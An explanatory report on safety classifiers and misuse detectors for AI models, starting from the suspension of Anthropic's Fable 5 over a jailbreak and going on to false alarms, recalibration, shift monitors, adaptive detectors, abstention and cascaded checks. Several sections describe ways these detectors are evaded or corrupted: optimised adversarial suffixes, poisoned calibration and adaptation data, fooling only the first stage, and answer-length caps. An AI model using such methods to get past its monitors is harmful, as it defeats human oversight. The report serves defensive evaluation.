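Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that dozens of security experts urged the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that they could slow down people who fix software flaws.

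The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks". The company didn't say how much more often, but reported that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, repeated the 99% figure and the admission about false alarms but had no independent measurement of either.

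The 99% figure covers one technique, and Anthropic did not claim that the classifier would stop other jailbreaks equally well. The company also played down the danger of the blocked behaviour. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic described the episode as routine defensive work that its safeguards had been blocking as a precaution.

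Whether a blocked request counts as a false alarm therefore depends partly on Anthropic's rules. In a more detailed account of the classifiers, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories. It meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk ones, such as developing exploits. It expected to allow many low-risk requests but still blocked a large fraction of them, including some searches for vulnerabilities that other tools could find. The fourth category was harmless requests, such as debugging and secure coding, so any blocks there were probably false alarms. By this standard, the July classifier added false alarms among harmless requests, where Anthropic least wanted them.

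Anthropic's admission is good evidence that responding to an evasion technique can raise the false-alarm rate of a widely used detector, because the company had no obvious reason to invent such a drawback. The complaints from June predate the new classifier, so they are not evidence for this effect. They concern the original safeguards, which Anthropic had deliberately made broad before anyone reported the jailbreak.

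Later updates reduced the number of blocked requests. The biology classifier that Anthropic retrained in August diverted about 85% fewer requests and passed many more everyday health questions, which shows that retraining can remove false alarms as well as add them. Anthropic still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. The company checked that the classifier still generally fired on harmful requests, but it did not publish detection rates from before and after, so it is not known whether the retrained version misses more of them.

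In September, Anthropic released an updated model, Fable 5.1, with new cybersecurity safeguards. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the improvement as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. These measures differ because interventions include correct blocks, and their number also falls when a company allows something it used to block. Anthropic had made such a change by letting Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. If 40 of every 100 interventions had been on requests to find vulnerabilities, allowing those requests would have cut interventions by 40% even if the classifier had become no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

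Customers may care little about the difference. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), one company founder said his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. But the difference matters a great deal for measuring the effect of retraining. Anthropic compared the September safeguards with the previous safeguards on Fable 5, which combined the broad limits from launch with the classifier from July. The 60% reduction therefore doesn't show how many false alarms the July classifier had added, or how many of those remained.

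## Recalibrating, abstaining and second checks

Operators can change how many false alarms a detector raises without retraining it. They can move the threshold applied to its scores, decline to decide some cases, or send those cases for a second check. They can also let the detector adapt to incoming inputs before anyone has labeled the attacks. Most of these remedies are quicker than retraining, but some give attackers a new way to influence the detector.

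### Recalibration

To recalibrate a detector, an operator sets a new threshold from the scores of a fresh sample of harmless inputs. The rule that Yun and colleagues used for adversarial images has an equivalent form that shows why its guarantee holds. With $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for the scores of the sample, the operator computes for each new input *x*

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

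and raises an alarm if $p(x)$ is at most α, the target false-alarm rate. Statisticians call $p(x)$ a *conformal p-value*. If the new input is harmless and exchangeable with the sample, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. Only the top α(*n* + 1) places set off an alarm, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α. The argument assumes nothing about the quality of the scores, so it holds even for a detector that catches no attacks.

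A low false-alarm target requires many harmless inputs. With *n* of them, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a detector with a target of 0.1% can never raise an alarm if *n* is below 999. Axelsson's target of 1 in 100,000 would require at least 99,999. An unlucky sample can also give a threshold that is too low. When Yun and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%, one sample in twenty produced a rate above 8.3% with 100 images per sample, and above 6.2% with 1,000. The typical error is roughly $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the target, so when $\alpha$ is 0.1%, even 10,000 harmless inputs leave an error of about a third of the target.

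Recalibration can't make the scores better at separating the classes, which is why the jailbreak detectors missed many more attacks after Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds.

### Attacks hidden in the calibration sample

The obvious source of fresh harmless inputs is recent traffic, which also contains attacks that nobody has labelled. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, worked out what these do to the threshold. If the sample contains $n_0$ harmless inputs and $n_1$ hidden attacks, the false-alarm rate satisfies

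$$F \;\le\; \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,\big(1-\alpha-q\big)$$

where *q* is the expected fraction of the hidden attacks that score at or below the threshold. When most of them score above it, *q* is small and the false-alarm rate ends up below the target. The operator pays for this in missed attacks.

The loss is worst when the target is low. In the bell-curve example, where harmless scores have a mean of 0 and attacks a mean of 3, a large clean sample and a target of 0.1% give a threshold of 3.09, which catches 46% of attacks. If one input in a thousand is an attack, the threshold rises to 3.24 and the detection rate drops to 40%. If the operator recalibrates during a wave of attacks that makes up 1% of traffic, the threshold rises to about 4.28 and the detector catches only 10%. The threshold is set so that 0.1% of the sample scores above it, and in this last case nearly all of those inputs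 are attacks.

Attacks that score low have the opposite effect, because they fill the bottom of the ranking and pull the threshold down. With *q* equal to 1, the bound becomes $\alpha\,(1 + n_1/(n_0+1))$, so attackers who supplied half of the sample could double the false-alarm rate. If they supplied a tenth, a target of 1% could rise to about 1.1%. Well-disguised attacks can therefore cause false alarms in a detector that recalibrates itself on live traffic, but it takes many of them. Bashari and colleagues consider this direction less common in practice, and in their tests on nine datasets, contamination consistently lowered the false-alarm rate.

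Deleting the highest scores from the sample, on the theory that they are probably attacks, raises the false-alarm rate if they are harmless. Suppose the sample has 1,000 harmless inputs and no attacks, the target is 1%, and the operator deletes the top ten. The new threshold falls below roughly the next eight scores too, and the true false-alarm rate is 1.9%. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person label the highest-scoring inputs, perhaps 50 of them, and remove only the confirmed attacks. This recovers much of the lost detection with little work, because the attacks that distort the threshold most are near the top of the ranking.

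### Shift monitors

An operator also has to know when to recalibrate. A shift monitor compares the scores of recent inputs with those of a reference sample and raises its own alarm when they differ too much. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one on four classifiers that screen prompts for language models. The monitor keeps the last *w* scores and computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

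$$D_w = \max_s \left|\hat F_{\text{recent}}(s) - \hat F_{\text{reference}}(s)\right|$$

Here $\hat F(s)$ is the fraction of scores at or below *s*. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest gap in each, and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of those 50 gaps.

In the main experiment, each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 mostly harmful prompts from a different source. In 694 of 800 runs, the monitor raised its alarm only after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. It raised an alarm at some point in every run, so the 106 failures were all false alarms by the monitor. With a window of 100 prompts, it took an average of 39.7 prompts to detect the change. In a smaller test with real jailbreaks from public collections and two of the classifiers, the monitor detected the change in 17 of 20 settings, after 32.6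 prompts on average.

These figures describe an abrupt and nearly complete change of traffic, which is much easier to notice than a few attacks among many harmless prompts. If attacks make up a fraction ε of the window, they can create a gap of at most ε. Between two samples of 100 from the same source, chance alone produces a gap of about $1.36\sqrt{2/100} = 0.19$ in one comparison out of twenty. This fits Leong's finding that the monitor needed attacks to make up about 20% of traffic before it detected them 80% of the time. By the same formula, noticing one attack in a thousand would take a window of about 3.7 million inputs. In simulation, CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a 4% share of attacks after about 930 prompts. On mixed harmless traffic, however, one run of CUSUM raised false alarms in every stream and another in only 6.6% of streams, and Leong could not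 reconcile the two.

The monitor also rarely detected the attacks that mattered most. Leong used 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that a program had optimised to fool one of the classifiers, a small model based on DeBERTa. That classifier's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because prompts that fool the classifier get the same low scores as harmless ones. The monitor for Llama Guard, which the suffixes had not targeted, detected them in 14 of 40 runs.

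When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the share of streams with a false alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the monitor on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%. The classifier itself scored 62% of the creative writing prompts as unsafe, and Leong removed those before testing the monitor.

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) presents a method that monitors a classifier's confidence. It calculates how often confidence should exceed a given level on familiar inputs, then raises an alarm if this happens too rarely in a window of new inputs. Because the method doesn't need to revisit the reference data each time, it is about 100,000 times faster than the best alternative tested. But an attack that makes the classifier confidently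 wrong would not lower the measured confidence.

### Letting the detector adapt during use

Attackers can normally keep changing an input until the current detector accepts it. *Test-time adaptation* lets the defender respond by updating the detector on the incoming inputs before it classifies them. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, applied this to detectors of AI-written text, which people evade with tools that rewrite the text to sound human. A single rewritten passage may be impossible to recognise, but passages from the same tool tend to resemble one another.

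Their main method needs examples known to be human and a batch of unlabelled incoming text, but no labelled examples of the new attack. In its ideal form, it looks for the detector *f* that solves

$$\min_f\; P_{\text{incoming}}\big(f(x)=\text{human}\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_{\text{known human}}\big(f(x)=\text{human}\big)=1$$

The detector must accept all the known human text and as little as possible of everything else. The practical version estimates what share of the batch is human, sets aside that share of the batch, choosing the texts that look most human, and trains on the rest as if they were AI-written. It then repeats these steps. Training takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

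Ren and colleagues had an AI agent write instructions for disguising AI-written versions of scientific abstracts, using the detector's verdicts as feedback. The commercial detector Pangram caught 96% of ordinary AI abstracts but only 27.0% of the disguised ones, while the adaptive detector caught 93.3%. These figures leave out false alarms, which can be worked out from balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of human text that passes). Pangram's balanced accuracy of 63.5% implies that it flagged almost no human abstracts, whereas the adaptive detector flagged about 10% of human sentences in the last of three rounds between detector and evader. Pangram might have caught more at a similar false-alarm rate, but the rates aren't directly comparable because it judged whole abstracts rather than sentences.

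A fairer comparison is with the researchers' own conventional detector, which has the same design and flagged about 11% of human sentences in that round. Although it had trained on labelled text from earlier rounds, it caught 49% of the disguised text, while the adaptive detector caught 99%. Moving last therefore gave the adaptive detector a large advantage at nearly the same false-alarm rate. A false-alarm rate of 10% per sentence would still be far too high wherever AI-written text is rare.

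Adaptation also helped when human writing changed. A conventional detector trained on abstracts from 2010 wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from that year and 26.6% of those from 2020. For an adaptive detector, the figures were 9.8% and 10.2%. This version used known AI text instead of known human text, because the human text had changed. It was worse at catching AI text. The version that uses known human text tends to flag new kinds of harmless input. If people start to write in a way that the known human examples don't include, the detector lowers its objective by classifying that writing as AI-generated.

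Attackers can also exploit the updates. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, studied image classifiers that many users share and that update on each batch of images. The attacker submits slightly altered images that steer the update so that the classifier gives a chosen label to any image with a particular mark. This worked about 90% of the time when the attacker's images were in the same batch as the marked ones. The attacker needed a copy of the original classifier but no access to other users' images. The mix of labels across the rest of the batch stayed close to normal, so monitoring only that mix would probably not reveal the attack.

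Those classifiers sorted images into many categories rather than detecting misuse. Against a misuse detector, the same method could in principle let marked attacks through or make marked harmless inputs set off false alarms. It resembles poisoning the retraining data, except that the update takes effect immediately and nobody tests it first.

### Abstention

A detector can also abstain on an input and pass it to a person or another system. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved that abstaining can protect a classifier even when an attacker with full knowledge of it chooses the test inputs freely. Their algorithm fits a classifier to labelled training examples, then searches for other classifiers of the same kind that agree with it on those examples but disagree with it on many of the unlabelled test inputs. The algorithm abstains wherever they disagree,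 because the training data don't show which classifier is right.

The result puts upper limits on both the share of test inputs that the classifier accepts and labels wrongly and the share of inputs from the training distribution that it rejects. It assumes that some classifier in the chosen family labels every input correctly, including the attacks. Both limits shrink roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, where *n* is the number of examples and *d* is the family's *VC dimension*, a measure of its flexibility. If *d* is 1,000, bringing the limits down to 1% would take about ten million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

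When attacks are rare, even a 1% limit on rejections allows many false alarms. If half of the training data is harmless, rejecting 1% of all the training data could mean rejecting 2% of the harmless inputs, or about 20,000 in a million. The limit also applies only to harmless inputs like those in the training data. If an office's first order confirmations look different from all its earlier mail, the algorithm may reject them all without violating the guarantee.

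Later theory assigns a penalty to each abstention. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards Optimally Abstaining from Prediction with OOD Test Examples*, showed that the extra loss need not exceed this penalty times the distance between the training and test distributions. If the only change is that one input in a thousand is now an attack, the distance is at most 0.001, so the extra loss need be at most a thousandth of the penalty. If harmless traffic has changed as well, the distance can be large, and so can the bound.

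Transcend, which Jordaney and colleagues developed for malware detectors in 2017, is a more practical method. It measures how well a program fits the class the detector assigned to it, using a conformal p-value, which is the share of known programs in that class that fit it no better than the new one. If the p-value is below a threshold, which can differ between classes, Transcend rejects the decision and analysts examine the program. Operators use past data to choose thresholds that balance the accuracy of the remaining decisions against the number of rejections.

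Rejection thresholds can go out of date, as happened when Kaya and colleagues moved a rejection method from a sandbox to users' computers. Some attacks may also look too typical to reject, as Yang and colleagues found with a successor to Transcend.

After each monitor alarm, Leong tried to correct for such changes by reweighting old examples to resemble the new inputs. For three of the four classifiers, the reweighting had no effect, without any warning. The method estimates weights by training a model to tell old inputs from new ones, and that model separated them so completely that every old example got the minimum weight. Compressing each input's internal representation to 32 numbers fixed the problem for two classifiers on one type of shift. Leong did not measure how often the corrected method abstained, so its effect on harmless users is unknown.

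### Sending doubtful cases to a second model

A second check can raise or lower the false-alarm rate, depending on how the operator combines the two verdicts. Suppose each of two detectors flags 5% of harmless inputs, independently of the other. Raising an alarm only when both flag an input gives a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, while raising one when either does gives 9.75%. Real detectors often make the same mistakes, so requiring both to flag an input usually reduces false alarms by less than this. This requirement also lets an attack succeed by fooling only one of them.

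Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, with the probe that reads Gemini's activations. The system passes prompts that score at or below the lower one, blocks those that score at or above the higher one, and sends the rest to a language model. Its false-alarm rate is

$$F = P(s \ge \tau_2 \,|\, \text{harmless}) + P(\tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \text{ and the second model objects} \,|\, \text{harmless})$$

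Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every case. The margins of error were wide.

Flash flagged 14.09% of harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks, compared with 6.71% for the probe, but only 0.3% of short coding prompts, compared with 0.7%. Beyond a certain point, sending Flash more cases increased the overall error. A second model reduces false alarms only if it is better on the cases where the first is uncertain, and a good average score doesn't guarantee that.

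### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules. The versions discussed here cover requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that one system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

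*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version that uses much less compute. A probe reads Claude's activations throughout every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines both scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or fewer than one in a hundred of those the probe had escalated. The false-alarm rate was therefore at most about one in 2,000, and presumably lower, since some of those refusals were probably correct.

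The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the progress, because the first figure counts conversations and the second counts queries, from different periods. Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own version of the older design:

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
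| One classifier that sees the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Adding a first stage hardly changed the refusal rate (0.038% to 0.036%), but together with newer models and better engineering, it made the system about five times cheaper. The larger drop in refusals came from judging Claude's answer together with the question. This also caught disguised answers that an output classifier could not detect, such as one that calls dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" because the user had asked for that code.

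The last column is less conclusive than it looks. At the older design's rate, testers would have found between three and four serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 queries, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Expert testers outside the main programme also found jailbreaks against the third system that worked on most questions, though this took automated tools and considerable effort.

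The second stage never sees inputs that the first stage passes, so an attacker only needs to fool the first check, which uses less compute. The probe was also more likely than the separate classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests. The overall false-alarm rate may not reveal this, because few users make such requests. The narrow subject probably also helps keep refusals low.

### Disagreement and missing answers

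Leong compared a classifier's scores with those of a second classifier and raised an alarm when they differed unusually, to catch attacks on the first. Of 49 optimised prompts that the DeBERTa classifier passed, comparison with Llama Guard caught 37 and comparison with Text-Moderation, another classifier, caught 46. Random suffixes of the same length set off the Llama Guard comparison only 6 times. But Leong had set the alarm level at the 95th percentile for clean inputs, so about 5% of clean inputs would cause false alarms. Prompting a language model, gpt-4o-mini, for a score worked better, catching 41 of the 49 with false alarms on 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts.

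An attacker with copies of both classifiers can try to fool both at once. In a test with two versions of a larger DeBERTa model, this succeeded on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally scored as unsafe.

A second check can also fail without being misled, by returning no answer. Some language models write out hidden reasoning before they answer, and a length cap set to save money may cut them off first. With a cap of 16 tokens, three such models returned no valid score in 100 attempts each. If the software replaces missing scores with a default, it will pass or block every unscored case regardless of content. OpenAI's o3 needed a cap of about 46 tokens to score half of the simple harmless prompts, but 117 for harmful prompts with optimised suffixes. A cap that works in tests on ordinary prompts may therefore fail on attacks.

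### Data and labels compared with retraining

| Remedy | Data needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Current harmless inputs and examples of the new attacks | Both classes |
| Recalibration | Fresh harmless inputs, at least 1/α − 1 of them | Confirmation that they are harmless, at least for the highest scores |
| Shift monitor | Reference scores from the full variety of ordinary traffic | None to raise an alarm, but some to find its cause |
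| Adaptation during use | A batch of incoming inputs with enough similar attacks in it | One class only |
| Abstention | The original training data and, for the method of Goldwasser and colleagues, the incoming inputs | The original labels, plus a reviewer's decision on each rejected input |
| Second check | Inputs for setting the thresholds, and a second model that makes different mistakes | Both classes for choosing the thresholds, but not necessarily examples of the new attack |

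Retraining is the only remedy in the table that always needs labelled examples of the new attack. Recent harmless inputs are harder to do without, and they can be difficult to get. Ren and colleagues point out that any text written since 2022 might have come from a language model, so verified human writing now costs money to collect. An operator who can label only a few inputs could choose the highest-scoring recent ones. The operator can then move confirmed attacks from the calibration sample to the next training set, and use the harmless inputs as *hard negatives*, examples that teach the detector what not to flag.
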